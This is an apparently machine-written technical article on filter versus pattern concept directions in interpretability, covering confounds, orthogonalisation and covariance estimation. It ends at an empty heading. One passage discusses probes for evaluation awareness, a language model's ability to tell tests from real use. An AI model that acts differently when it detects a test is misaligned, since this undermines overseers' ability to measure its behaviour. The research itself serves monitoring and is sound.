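# Choosing between filter and pattern directions for a concept: detection accuracy against interpretability

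## Two kinds of direction for one concept

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called its activation for that input, which later layers build on. These numbers aren't labeled, but people who inspect a network want to ask about things they can name, such as stripes in a photograph, a band-aid beside a mole, or a harmful request in a chat. Interpretability research, which studies how networks work inside, often represents such a concept by a single vector in the space of activations, called a concept direction. This practice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the presence of a concept moves activations along a fixed direction. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) note in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that the evidence for this hypothesis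 comes mostly from the success of linear classifiers at reading concepts from activations.

Two different vectors can represent the same concept. The filter is the weight vector of a linear classifier that detects the concept. The pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept is present. In a trained network, the two can be more than 70 degrees apart, so anyone who wants to detect, describe, steer by or remove a concept, or test its influence, has to choose between them. A rule from brain imaging is to use filters for detection and patterns for explanation.

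### Concept activation vectors

The best-known method for finding a concept direction comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To study what an image classifier does with stripes, for example, an analyst runs photographs of striped objects and a second set of random photographs through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. This classifier computes wᵀx, the sum of the coordinates of the activation x weighted by the vector w, and labels the activation "striped" when the sum exceeds a threshold. The activations that score exactly at the threshold form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and w is perpendicular to it. Kim and colleagues named w the concept activation vector, or CAV. Some of their experiments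 used only 30 images from a search engine to define a concept.

Their paper also describes a CAV more loosely, as a vector "in the direction of the values" of the concept's examples. That is closer to a pattern, while the classifier produces a filter. The two descriptions give the same vector only if activations vary in a particularly simple way.

The variance of one coordinate of an activation measures its spread around its average. The covariance of two coordinates is positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero when they have no linear relation. The covariance matrix of the activation, Cov(x), contains the covariances of all pairs of coordinates, with the variances on its diagonal. The within-class covariance compares each example only with the average for its own label, so striped photographs are compared with the striped average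 and random ones with the random average. It captures how photographs with the same label differ from one another. Striped photographs, for example, may differ in lighting, camera angle or the object that has the stripes.

### Forward and backward models

The concept label t is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear model can predict t from the activation or the activation from t. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain the difference in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* for recordings of brain activity, where x holds the readings of many electrodes or scanner voxels.

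A forward model predicts the activation from the concept. It treats x as the label times a vector a, plus noise, and a is the pattern. Fitting it takes one simple regression per coordinate, which gives

a = Cov(x, t) / Var(t)

Each entry of the pattern depends only on its own coordinate and the label. Adding or dropping other coordinates leaves it unchanged.

A backward model predicts the concept from the activation. It looks for the vector w that brings wᵀx as close as possible to t, and w is the filter. This is one regression on all the coordinates together, and its least-squares solution is

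w = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, t), which is proportional to Cov(x)⁻¹ a

The inverse covariance ties the entries to one another, so the weight on any coordinate depends on what the others measure.

For a two-valued label the pattern reduces to something very simple. Let p be the share of examples with the concept, μ₁ their average activation, and μ₀ the average of the rest. Then

Cov(x, t) = E[x t] − E[x] E[t] = p μ₁ − p (p μ₁ + (1 − p) μ₀) = p (1 − p) (μ₁ − μ₀)

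Var(t) = p (1 − p)

a = μ₁ − μ₀

The pattern is the difference between the two groups' means, regardless of the groups' relative sizes. Some papers use labels of +1 and −1, which halves the pattern's length but doesn't change its direction.

The filter also has a classical form, the Fisher discriminant, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. It is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance. For classes with Gaussian distributions and equal covariance, no linear detector does better. The least-squares filter above uses the covariance of all examples pooled together, but it has the same direction, because pooling only adds a term along the mean difference to the within-class covariance, and that term changes only the filter's length. Support vector machines and logistic regression, the usual classifiers for CAVs, penalise errors differently and give somewhat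 different filters.

Someone who has only a trained classifier can still recover a pattern from it. The step is to run the forward regression with the classifier's score wᵀx in place of the label:

a = Cov(x, wᵀx) / Var(wᵀx) = Cov(x) w / Var(wᵀx)

Haufe and colleagues proved that multiplying a filter by the data covariance gives, up to length, the pattern in the only forward model whose noise is uncorrelated with the score. The Fisher discriminant's filter is the inverse covariance times the mean difference, so multiplying it by the covariance gives the mean difference, again up to length. The cancellation is not exact if the classifier uses regularisation (a penalty on large weights) or a loss other than squared error.

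The conversion requires data as well as weights, because the same weight vector w yields different patterns under different covariances. The resulting pattern relates to the concept only indirectly, through the classifier's score. If the classifier detects the concept poorly, the noise left in its score carries over into the pattern, so Haufe and colleagues advise interpreting a pattern only together with the classifier's accuracy.

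Filter and pattern point in the same direction when the noise is equal in all directions, because the covariance is then a multiple of the identity matrix and its inverse only rescales the pattern. For a single concept, it is enough that variation along the mean difference is uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it. Even then, the agreement depends on the units. If every activation's third coordinate is multiplied by a thousand, the pattern's third entry is also multiplied by a thousand, while the filter's is divided by a thousand, which keeps the scores the same. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proved this for logistic regression without regularisation in *Navigating Neural Space*.

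Language models do not come close to meeting these conditions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the vectors for 150 linear classifiers, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The median similarity between the converted pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 in both models. This is largely expected, since the algebra would make it exactly 1 for a least-squares classifier. The more important result is the low median similarity between the weight vector, or filter, and the pattern, which was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of roughly 73 and 77 degrees. The filter is still related to the pattern, because two random vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions have a cosine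 very near zero. A filter at a full right angle to the mean difference could not detect the concept at all, because both groups would have the same average score.

Different fields use different terms for this distinction. Statisticians speak of generative and discriminative models, and neuroscientists speak of encoding and decoding. Doumanoglou and colleagues call the pattern the encoding or writing direction and the filter the decoding or reading direction. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few components. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note that the encoder of such a network, which computes how strongly a component is present, acts as a filter, and the decoder, which adds the component back, acts as a pattern.

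### A subtraction with two channels

The simplest case in which the two vectors differ comes from Haufe and colleagues. Two channels record from the brain. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest s, which tracks the experimental condition, together with a strong interfering signal d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up the heartbeat alone:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is w = (1, −1). The signal appears only in channel 1, so the pattern is a = (1, 0).

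The formulas give the same answer. Suppose the signal and heartbeat are uncorrelated, with variances S and D. The covariance matrix then has the rows (S + D, D) and (D, D). Multiplying it by the filter gives (S + D − D, D − D), which is (S, 0). The score is the signal s, which has variance S, and dividing by S gives the pattern (1, 0).

The heartbeat is a distractor, meaning variation in the data that is unrelated to the concept label and that a filter learns to cancel. The weight of −1 on channel 2 only cancels the heartbeat. Channel 2 does not carry the signal, so it would be wrong to read the weights as showing that both channels carry it equally strongly, with opposite signs. According to Haufe and colleagues, the two nonzero weights support only the inference that at least one of the channels contains the signal. Using the pattern as a detector leaves the heartbeat in the output, which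 is just x₁.

A filter can even give its largest weight to a channel that has no information about the class by itself. In a second example from the same paper, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so channel 2 is again uninformative alone. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on channel 2 as on channel 1. Converting it gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0). None of this is due to estimation error. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress the noise, so each weight is a compromise between the two tasks. Nothing in the weight shows how much of it is due to either task, and its sign is no more reliable than its size.

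Pahde and colleagues count any information in a neural network that is unrelated to the concept label as a distractor. This includes the signals of other concepts as well as ordinary noise. For a classifier that detects band-aids in photographs of skin, the colour of the mole is a distractor, even though the network may have been built to assess it.

### The claim about detection and explanation

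Haufe and colleagues motivated the distinction with two uses of brain recordings. A brain-computer interface that lets a paralysed patient communicate has to infer the patient's mental state as accurately as possible, and nobody needs to interpret its weights. For surgery, they pose the question "Where can a surgeon cut, without damaging a certain brain function?" A surgeon who relied on classifier weights to answer it could cut in the wrong place and overlook the right one. They claim that the two aims are equally important and call for different analyses, with backward models for accurate extraction and forward models for interpretation.

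A vector is "interpretable", in the narrow sense used here, if it has significant nonzero entries only at channels whose activity is statistically related to the process under study. Patterns, unlike filters, have this property. But a confound in the examples can produce a statistical relation, so a pattern will also show channels that respond to some other process correlated with the one under study.

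The idea reached concept directions in two steps. First, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, extended it from brain recordings to image classifiers, using the same arithmetic with a signal along (1, 0), a distractor along (1, 1) and a filter of (1, −1). They noted that if the distractor turns, the filter must turn with it to keep cancelling it, but turning the signal changes only the filter's length or sign, so a weight vector's direction depends mostly on the distractor. They then treated each neuron of VGG-16, a standard image network, as a small linear model whose output y replaces the label, and computed its pattern as Cov(x, y) / Var(y), which they identify as the neuroimaging formula. In the higher layers, the neurons' own weight vectors captured the signal hardly better than random directions. Been Kim, the lead author of the CAV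 paper, was a co-author, but CAVs remained classifier weights. Second, Pahde and colleagues replaced the neuron's output with a human-supplied concept label and named the result the pattern-CAV.

They write that filters predict the presence of a concept accurately but "fall short in precisely modeling the direction of the concept signal". They expect pattern-CAVs to work better when a method relies on the direction itself, as in testing how a model's output responds to a concept or training a model to stop using one. For deciding whether a sample contains a concept, however, they write that "filter-based CAVs might be a better choice". Their example is the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which scores each activation against a set of CAVs and predicts from the scores alone. Such a model depends on where the decision boundary lies, so a CAV that points away from the true concept direction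 does it little harm.

The meaning of a pattern changed somewhat when the idea moved from electrodes to network activations. An electrode has a place on the head, so a pattern over electrodes is a map that a surgeon could use. The coordinates of an activation have no such place, and a pattern over them gives a line along which activations move. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead use the filter to locate a concept, since scoring each patch of an image against it shows where in the picture the concept appears. They use the pattern to answer a causal question, how the network's prediction responds when the amount of the concept varies. Fel and colleagues also favour the pattern for specifying which concepts a model may rely on because, they argue, it is the direction along which the concept changes the activation. "Explanation" therefore now covers several uses that Haufe and colleagues did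 not test, including measuring a model's sensitivity to a concept, steering the model and erasing a concept from it. A pattern that faithfully describes the activations could still be the wrong vector for any of these uses.

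## Correlated concepts and confounds in the example set

A pattern describes how activations differ between two groups of examples, and the groups often differ in more than the concept. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, people who wear neckties are mostly men, so they have beards more often and blond hair less often than people without neckties. A mean difference for "necktie" therefore also reflects differences in gender, beards and hair colour.

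To see how much it picks up, split the activation into the concept's own contribution and everything else:

x = t v₁ + r

Here t is the concept label and v₁ is the concept's own direction, meaning the change in the activation when the concept changes and nothing else does. The remainder r contains all other content and noise. The formula for the pattern then gives

a = Cov(x, t) / Var(t) = v₁ + Cov(r, t) / Var(t)

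The last term disappears if r has the same average in both groups, as it does when the label is independent of everything else that varies. Otherwise the pattern is a sum of two vectors, and more examples of the same kind only make the estimate of that sum more precise. Fel and colleagues state this condition for the mean difference, which they say finds a concept's direction when "other factors are controlled".

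Now suppose the remainder consists of a second concept and noise:

x = c₁ v₁ + c₂ v₂ + noise

Each c is 1 or 0, and c₁ is the label. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

μ₁ − μ₀ = v₁ + b v₂

b = P(c₂ = 1 | c₁ = 1) − P(c₂ = 1 | c₁ = 0)

So b is how much more often concept 2 occurs with concept 1 than without it. It is positive for beards and neckties and negative for blond hair and neckties, so the necktie pattern points partly away from blond hair. Each additional correlated concept adds its own term, and small terms add up. For example, if ten other concepts each have b = 0.2 and a direction as long as v₁, and these directions are at right angles to one another and to v₁, together they turn the pattern 32° away from v₁.

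### Two worked cases

Suppose half of the examples have concept 1. Concept 2 occurs in 80% of these and in 20% of the others, so b = 0.6. Both directions have length 1, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction. Within each group, c₂ has variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-class covariance is 0.16 v₂v₂ᵀ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix.

In the first case v₁ and v₂ are at right angles. The pattern is v₁ + 0.6 v₂, which lies 31° from v₁ whatever the noise. The Fisher discriminant divides each component by its within-class variance:

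w ∝ v₁ / σ² + 0.6 v₂ / (0.16 + σ²)

At a noise variance of 0.01, the v₂ component is 0.035 times as large as the v₁ component, and the filter is 2° off. At 0.25, the ratio is 0.37 and the filter is 20° off. The filter moves because concept 2 is evidence for concept 1. With little noise, the filter can read concept 1 directly and needs almost no weight on concept 2. More noise makes that reading less reliable, so some weight on concept 2 improves the estimate. As the noise grows further, the filter approaches the pattern.

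In the second case, v₂ is at 45° to v₁ and the noise is close to zero. The pattern is now only 17° from v₁, since v₂ points partly along v₁. The filter is 45° from v₁, on the side opposite v₂, because it must be at right angles to v₂ to cancel the variation in concept 2. It is a close to perfect detector because its score depends only on concept 1.

The table compares these angles with those for a balanced set, where concept 2 is equally common in both groups and b is zero.

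| Angle between v₁ and v₂ | Noise variance | Pattern's error, b = 0.6 | Filter's error, b = 0.6 | Pattern's error, b = 0 | Filter's error, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.01 | 31° | 2° | 0° | 0° |
| 90° | 0.25 | 31° | 20° | 0° | 0° |
| 45° | near 0 | 17° | 45° | 0° | 45° |

Correlation between the labels changes the pattern, and overlap between the directions changes the filter. An analyst can remove the correlation by choosing different examples, but not the overlap, which is a property of the network. Correlation can also change the filter, as the middle row shows, but only when noise makes the correlated concept useful for detecting the target concept.

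### How a confound comes to light

Good accuracy doesn't rule out a confound. In the worked cases, a detector that responded only to concept 2 would still label 80% of the test examples correctly if they had the same correlation.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to measure the problem in ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained ordinary classifier CAVs for 148 kinds of object, then collected images that each CAV's classifier wrongly accepted as containing its object. They trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from other images without the object. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second classifier detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary classifier. The two weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, and the researchers conclude that ordinary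 CAVs depend heavily on spurious correlations. However, some of that similarity comes from the procedure. The false positives were selected for their high scores under the first classifier, so a second classifier trained on them would recover part of the first one's direction even if only noise had produced those scores.

A more direct test changes the suspected confound and holds the concept fixed. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies this test to evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers often look for this ability by training a linear classifier to separate activations on benchmark questions from those on ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions have a rigid format, such as a list of lettered options. If every benchmark question in the example set has that format and no user request does, then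 b = 1 for format.

Devbunova trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect evaluation prompts, using training prompts matched for length. Another language model then rewrote real user requests in benchmark format. The classifier labeled 94.5% of these rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of the conversational evaluation prompts. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without the rigid format had almost no effect, so the classifier was responding to the format rather than to formal language.

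Training on all four combinations of format and purpose reduced the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%, and the new classifier recognised all the conversational evaluation prompts. However, it may have learned to detect which dataset a prompt came from rather than whether it is an evaluation, because all the deployment prompts came from one collection of user chats and the evaluation prompts came from other datasets.

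A large response to the swap is a fault in a detector, but it doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. In the second worked case, adding concept 2 raises the score along v₁ itself by 0.71 times as much as adding concept 1 does, because the two directions overlap. A better check for a direction is to change only the concept and see which way the activation moves. Pahde and colleagues use this movement as the true concept direction in their controlled experiments, for example by comparing an image with a timestamp to the same image without one.

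### Contaminated directions in language models

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately added a confound to the example set. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, and sorted the examples into five topics. One set kept the natural mixture of topics, while another took about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their mean-based vector was the concept's average activation minus the average of all the class means. With the skewed set, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so its topic component was 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. Its steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and instruction following, fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale of 0 to 2. Subtracting the known topic direction from the vector raised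 the score to 0.583.

The model's own mistakes can also create a confound. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right on nearly all the entailments and wrong on all 4,957 contradictions. The mean difference between successes and failures is meant to capture correct reasoning, but here it mostly reflects the difference between entailment and contradiction items.

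Adding the resulting vector only on contradiction items raised accuracy to 100%. When Yuan and Vlachos then added it on 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 new false answers of "contradiction". On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the model's output score for the label word gave the same accuracy as the vector. A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, also reduced accuracy on entailments, to 44.2%, so the choice of estimator did not explain the failure.

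The confound is harder to see when the label sounds like a concept. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) estimate a direction for "unknown" as part of a wider comparison of detection and steering. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model answered each question once by always choosing its most likely next token and five more times by random sampling. They labeled a question unknown if none of the six answers was correct.

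The models abstained on most questions, so abstentions dominate the unknown class. Questions with an abstention as the main answer make up 82% of it in LLaMA, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma, and wrong answers make up the rest. The mean difference is a weighted average of two differences. For Qwen it is

a = 0.92 (μ_abstain − μ_known) + 0.08 (μ_wrong − μ_known)

where "known" means that at least one of the six answers was correct. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, the vector mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. They did not estimate a direction from wrong answers alone, which would have kept abstention out of the comparison. Adding the existing vector made the models abstain more often, but that would happen whether it carries missing knowledge or only the decision to decline.

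The label also counts as unknown some questions that the model can occasionally answer. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the right answer in each random sample, there is a 77% chance that none of the five samples is right.

### Removing the correlation

Paired examples are the most direct remedy for confounds. Each pair contains an input with the concept and a copy without it, and the pattern is the average difference within pairs. Properties that both inputs share cancel out, even if nobody labeled them. Fel and colleagues, for instance, placed 64 birds on both land and water backgrounds to find a direction for the background. The analyst must be able to edit the concept alone, which is easy for a timestamp on a photograph but much harder for a person's age.

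Text allows similar contrasts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) computes its direction from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, once as a user's request for help and once as part of a test. The pairs match in style, length and topic but differ in explicit references to tests or benchmarks, so the direction may represent those words rather than the model's belief that it is being tested. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses existing answers. For each question, it subtracts the average activation on the incorrect answers from the activation on the best answer, then averages over questions. This removes the subject of the question, but if correct answers tend to be longer, the vector still includes that difference in length.

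Balancing works without pairs but needs a label for each confound and examples of every combination. Suppose an analyst has 100 examples with concept 1 and 100 without it, in the proportions of the worked cases. Only 20 examples have concept 1 without concept 2, and another 20 have concept 2 without concept 1. Cutting all four groups to 20 leaves 80 of the 200 examples. Weighting the groups equally keeps all the data, but the estimate then depends heavily on the two small groups. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures across the two answers, but their Llama model had no successful contradictions to put in the balanced set.

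Another option is to regress the activations on both labels at once:

x = β₀ + c₁ β₁ + c₂ β₂ + noise

The coefficient β₁ is a covariate-adjusted pattern. It compares examples that have the same value of c₂, so b does not affect it, and it equals v₁ in both worked cases regardless of the angle between the directions. Like balancing, this method requires a label for the confound, and it also assumes that the two concepts' effects add. If stripes changed the activation differently on clothing and on animals, β₁ would be an average of the two effects.

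A correlation of ρ between the labels makes the estimate of β₁ less precise, multiplying its sampling variance by 1 / (1 − ρ²) compared with a set of the same size whose labels are uncorrelated. In the worked cases ρ is 0.6, which makes the variance 1.56 times as large and the standard error 25% larger. If the labels always agree, as format and purpose do in the usual evaluation-awareness set, the factor is infinite and no regression can separate their effects.

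Regressing activations on both labels together avoids a loss that occurs when the confound is removed first. If an analyst regresses activations on the confound alone, subtracts the prediction, and then takes the mean difference for the concept, the subtraction also removes part of concept 1, because the concepts are correlated. In the worked cases the result is 0.64 v₁, which has the right direction but is 36% too small in magnitude. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes the same loss when correcting models' predictions of quality. A longer story may also be a better one, so subtracting what length predicts removes some real quality, and the paper treats its corrected results as lower bounds.

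Projection, which Xenos and colleagues used to remove the known topic, requires knowing the confound's direction, v₂, and subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it. The result is v₁ if and only if v₁ and v₂ are at right angles. When they are 45° apart, projection also removes the part of v₁ that lies along v₂. The remaining vector is 45° from v₁, in the same direction as the noise-free filter.

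Xenos and colleagues' own method needs no topic labels. It uses examples of other concepts to find directions along which activations vary more for the target concept than for the others, and it keeps only the part of the mean difference in those directions. On the skewed set it scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 from removing the known topic. The method depends on the unwanted variation also appearing in the other concepts' examples, since a confound found only in the target's examples could look like part of the concept.

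### Making correlated concepts orthogonal

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust the directions of many concepts together. They start from patterns and add a penalty on pairs that are not at right angles:

L = L_pattern + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between CCᵀ and the identity matrix. The weight α sets its strength, and a second weight, β, can increase the penalty on chosen pairs. The method needs labels for all the concepts but no edited images or changes to the network.

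They tested it on two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, using CelebA and a set of synthetic birds. In the bird images, each type of beak appears with a particular type of tail 70% of the time and with each of two other tails 15% of the time. After 300 rounds of optimisation, the directions were at or near right angles to each other in all the experiments. Average AUROC usually rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value.

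The effect of the penalty depends on its strength, α, which was varied from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ for VGG16 on CelebA. Values between 10⁻⁴ and 1 made the vectors orthogonal and kept detection as good as before or slightly better, but much larger values sharply reduced AUROC. Detection also got worse for some individual concepts, which the averages don't show. In another run on the same network and dataset, "pale skin" gained the most AUROC and "young" lost the most.

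These measurements don't show that the new directions are closer to the true ones. The penalty rewards right angles, and AUROC measures detection, which a vector can do well without pointing in the concept's true direction. A removal experiment gives better evidence. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and to 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to use it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and to 10% of those without one, which gives b = 0.4 for the box.

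Subtracting activations along the ordinary timestamp pattern made the network only slightly more accurate when every test image had a timestamp, and clearly less accurate on clean images. The orthogonalised pattern gave good accuracy on both sets. In an image generator, adding the ordinary "necktie" pattern also added moustaches and glasses to some faces, while the orthogonalised pattern added a necktie with less change to the rest of the image.

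The method assumes that the concepts' own directions are orthogonal. Erogullari and colleagues argue that a space with many more dimensions than concepts has enough room for this, but the directions in a given network need not be orthogonal. In the worked case where v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, the closest orthogonal pair to the two contaminated patterns is exactly v₁ and v₂. When they are at 45°, each vector in the closest orthogonal pair is 22.5° off, which is worse than the 17° error of the untreated pattern. Joint regression makes no assumption about the angle, so it is safer when labels for both concepts are available and every combination occurs.

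### Which causal conclusions the two models allow

Whether a pattern shows an effect of the concept depends on how the label arose. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) distinguish stimulus-based experiments, where the condition comes before the brain activity (a researcher plays a sound), from response-based experiments, where it comes after (a person moves a hand).

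Their rules concern individual features of a recording. A feature is relevant to an encoding model if it depends statistically on the label. It is relevant to a decoding model if it helps predict the label even when all the other features are known. For jointly Gaussian variables, these conditions correspond to nonzero entries in the pattern and the filter, respectively. The rules also assume that causal effects never cancel exactly, so that statistical independence reflects the causal structure.

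If a feature depends on a stimulus, then the stimulus affects the feature, the feature affects the stimulus, or something else affects both. Randomising the stimulus leaves only the first explanation, so every nonzero entry in the pattern marks an effect of the stimulus. The filter, however, can put weight on a feature that the stimulus doesn't affect, such as a heartbeat channel used to cancel interference. It can also give no weight to a feature that the stimulus does affect, if another feature already supplies the same information.

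In a response-based experiment, even the pattern is ambiguous. A nonzero entry may mark a cause of the response, or the feature and the response may share a hidden cause. Only a zero entry is conclusive, since it rules the feature out as a cause. Comparing the two models adds information mainly where they disagree:

| Entry in pattern | Entry in filter | Randomised stimulus | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
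| Nonzero | Nonzero | An effect, direct or indirect | A possible cause |
| Nonzero | Zero | An indirect effect, through other recorded features | Not a direct cause |
| Zero | Nonzero | Not an effect, but helps to interpret other features | Not a cause, but helps to interpret other features |
| Zero | Zero | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to recordings from 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. With the encoding model alone, they could identify effects of the instruction but could not separate direct effects from indirect ones. Adding the decoding model gave evidence that the instruction directly affected rhythms over sensorimotor or visual areas, but affected activity in areas such as the precuneus only through other brain processes. They note that for linear models with Gaussian variables, Haufe and colleagues' conversion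 produces an encoding model from a trained decoder, so both sets of rules can be used.

The rules apply to any encoding and decoding models fitted to experimental data, including models of network activations, but applying them takes some care. Adding a timestamp to randomly chosen images randomises the stimulus, so the resulting pattern shows the timestamp's effect on the activations. If the examples are instead photographs that already contain neckties, the stimulus is not randomised, and the common causes of neckties and beards contribute to the term b v₂. The distinction between direct and indirect effects is also less useful within a single layer, because the network usually computes the layer's coordinates in parallel from earlier activations.

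Labels taken from a model's own answers are response-based. The "success" label in Yuan and Vlachos's test and the "unknown" label both depend on what the model says after it has processed the question. A nonzero entry in either pattern may mark something that leads to the answer or something that merely accompanies it. Randomising the questions would not remove this ambiguity, because the analyst still wouldn't control which answer the model gives.

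## Estimating the two directions from limited data

Even examples without confounds give only an estimate of a direction. An analyst may have a few dozen or a few thousand examples of a concept, while an activation has thousands of coordinates, or more than a million in some image networks. This shortage of examples affects both the filter and the pattern, but the filter more, because it depends on an inverse covariance matrix that can't be estimated well from a small sample.

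### What each vector requires

The mean difference requires only two averages, though its sampling error still depends on the noise. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, d the number of coordinates, and τ the average within-class variance per coordinate (the sum of Σ's diagonal divided by d). With n₁ independent examples of the concept and n₀ examples without it, the estimate â misses the true mean difference a by an expected squared distance of

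E‖â − a‖² = d τ (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1 within a class, and the true mean difference has length 16, or a quarter of a standard deviation per coordinate. The estimated mean difference is typically about 39° from the true direction with 50 examples per class, and about 14° with 500. If the variances are unequal, the error is largest along the directions in which activations vary most.

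Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, use this estimate as a cheap replacement for the support vector machine. Their method subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the concept's examples. The result points along the mean difference whatever the group sizes, since

μ₁ − (n₁ μ₁ + n₀ μ₀) / (n₁ + n₀) = n₀ (μ₁ − μ₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

On large image networks, the method was on average 46.4 times as fast as a support vector machine, and at best 63.6 times as fast. For EVA-02, whose layers have about 900,000 coordinates on average, it cut the time per vector from 302 seconds to 6.

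The Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹a, requires the inverse covariance as well as the mean difference. Converting a trained classifier's weights into a pattern with Cov(x) w requires the covariance but no inverse. The analyst can do this without building the covariance matrix, by computing the classifier's score for each example and then the covariance of each coordinate with that score.

### A covariance matrix without an inverse

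With n examples in two classes, an estimate of Σ uses at most n − 2 independent deviations from the class averages, because the deviations in each class add up to zero. If d is larger than n − 2, the sample shows no variation along some directions. The estimated matrix is then singular, so it lacks the inverse that the Fisher formula requires. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 concept images and 60 random ones, which leaves 118 independent deviations for layers with more than 100,000 coordinates on average.

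Having more examples than coordinates removes the zero variances, but the inverse covariance can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many examples as coordinates. When the number of coordinates is large, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances along the sample's principal axes will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The inverse then weights some directions about 34 times as heavily as others that should have the same weight, with the most weight on the directions whose variance is most underestimated.

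Schmalwasser and colleagues tried the plain Fisher discriminant on eight image networks. Its average accuracy on held-out images ranged from 0.63 to 0.90, compared with 0.83 to 0.97 for the mean-based vector. It did worst on RegNetY, the network with the largest layers, where it reached 0.63 and the mean-based vector reached 0.97. But on ViT-B/16 the discriminant was more accurate, at 0.89 compared with 0.83, so even a poor covariance estimate can contain useful information.

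There are two standard repairs. A ridge term adds the same amount λ to the variance in every direction, replacing Σ with Σ + λI. Shrinkage takes a weighted average of the estimated covariance and a matrix with equal variance in all directions:

(1 − γ) Σ + γ τ I

Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf's method computes γ from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance matrix's entries. Both repairs give the same direction when λ = γτ / (1 − γ), so they differ only in how the analyst sets the strength. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage needs no validation set, but the γ that gives the most accurate covariance matrix may not give the most accurate detector. An analyst who cares about detection can instead choose the λ with the highest AUROC on held-out examples.

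### From the filter to the mean difference

The ridge term also connects the two kinds of direction. Sadeghi and Becker define a family of vectors

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ a

and use it to compare detection with steering. Along a principal axis with variance s, the formula divides the mean difference's component by s + λ. When λ is far below s, this is nearly the full Fisher correction. When λ is far above every s, all the components are divided by about the same number, and the vector points along the mean difference.

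Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ because the same raw λ has different effects in different models. At the layers they study, τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Setting λ to 1 would therefore add 100 times the average variance in LLaMA and less than a thousandth of it in Gemma. At λ = τ, the estimated covariance and the equal-variance matrix have the same weight, which corresponds to γ = 0.5.

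If Σ is singular, letting λ approach zero produces the part of the mean difference that lies outside the space of the within-class deviations, not the Fisher discriminant. Along this direction, all training examples with the concept get one score and all those without it get another. The separation looks perfect on the training set, but new examples will not fall on those two values.

### What a trained classifier converges to

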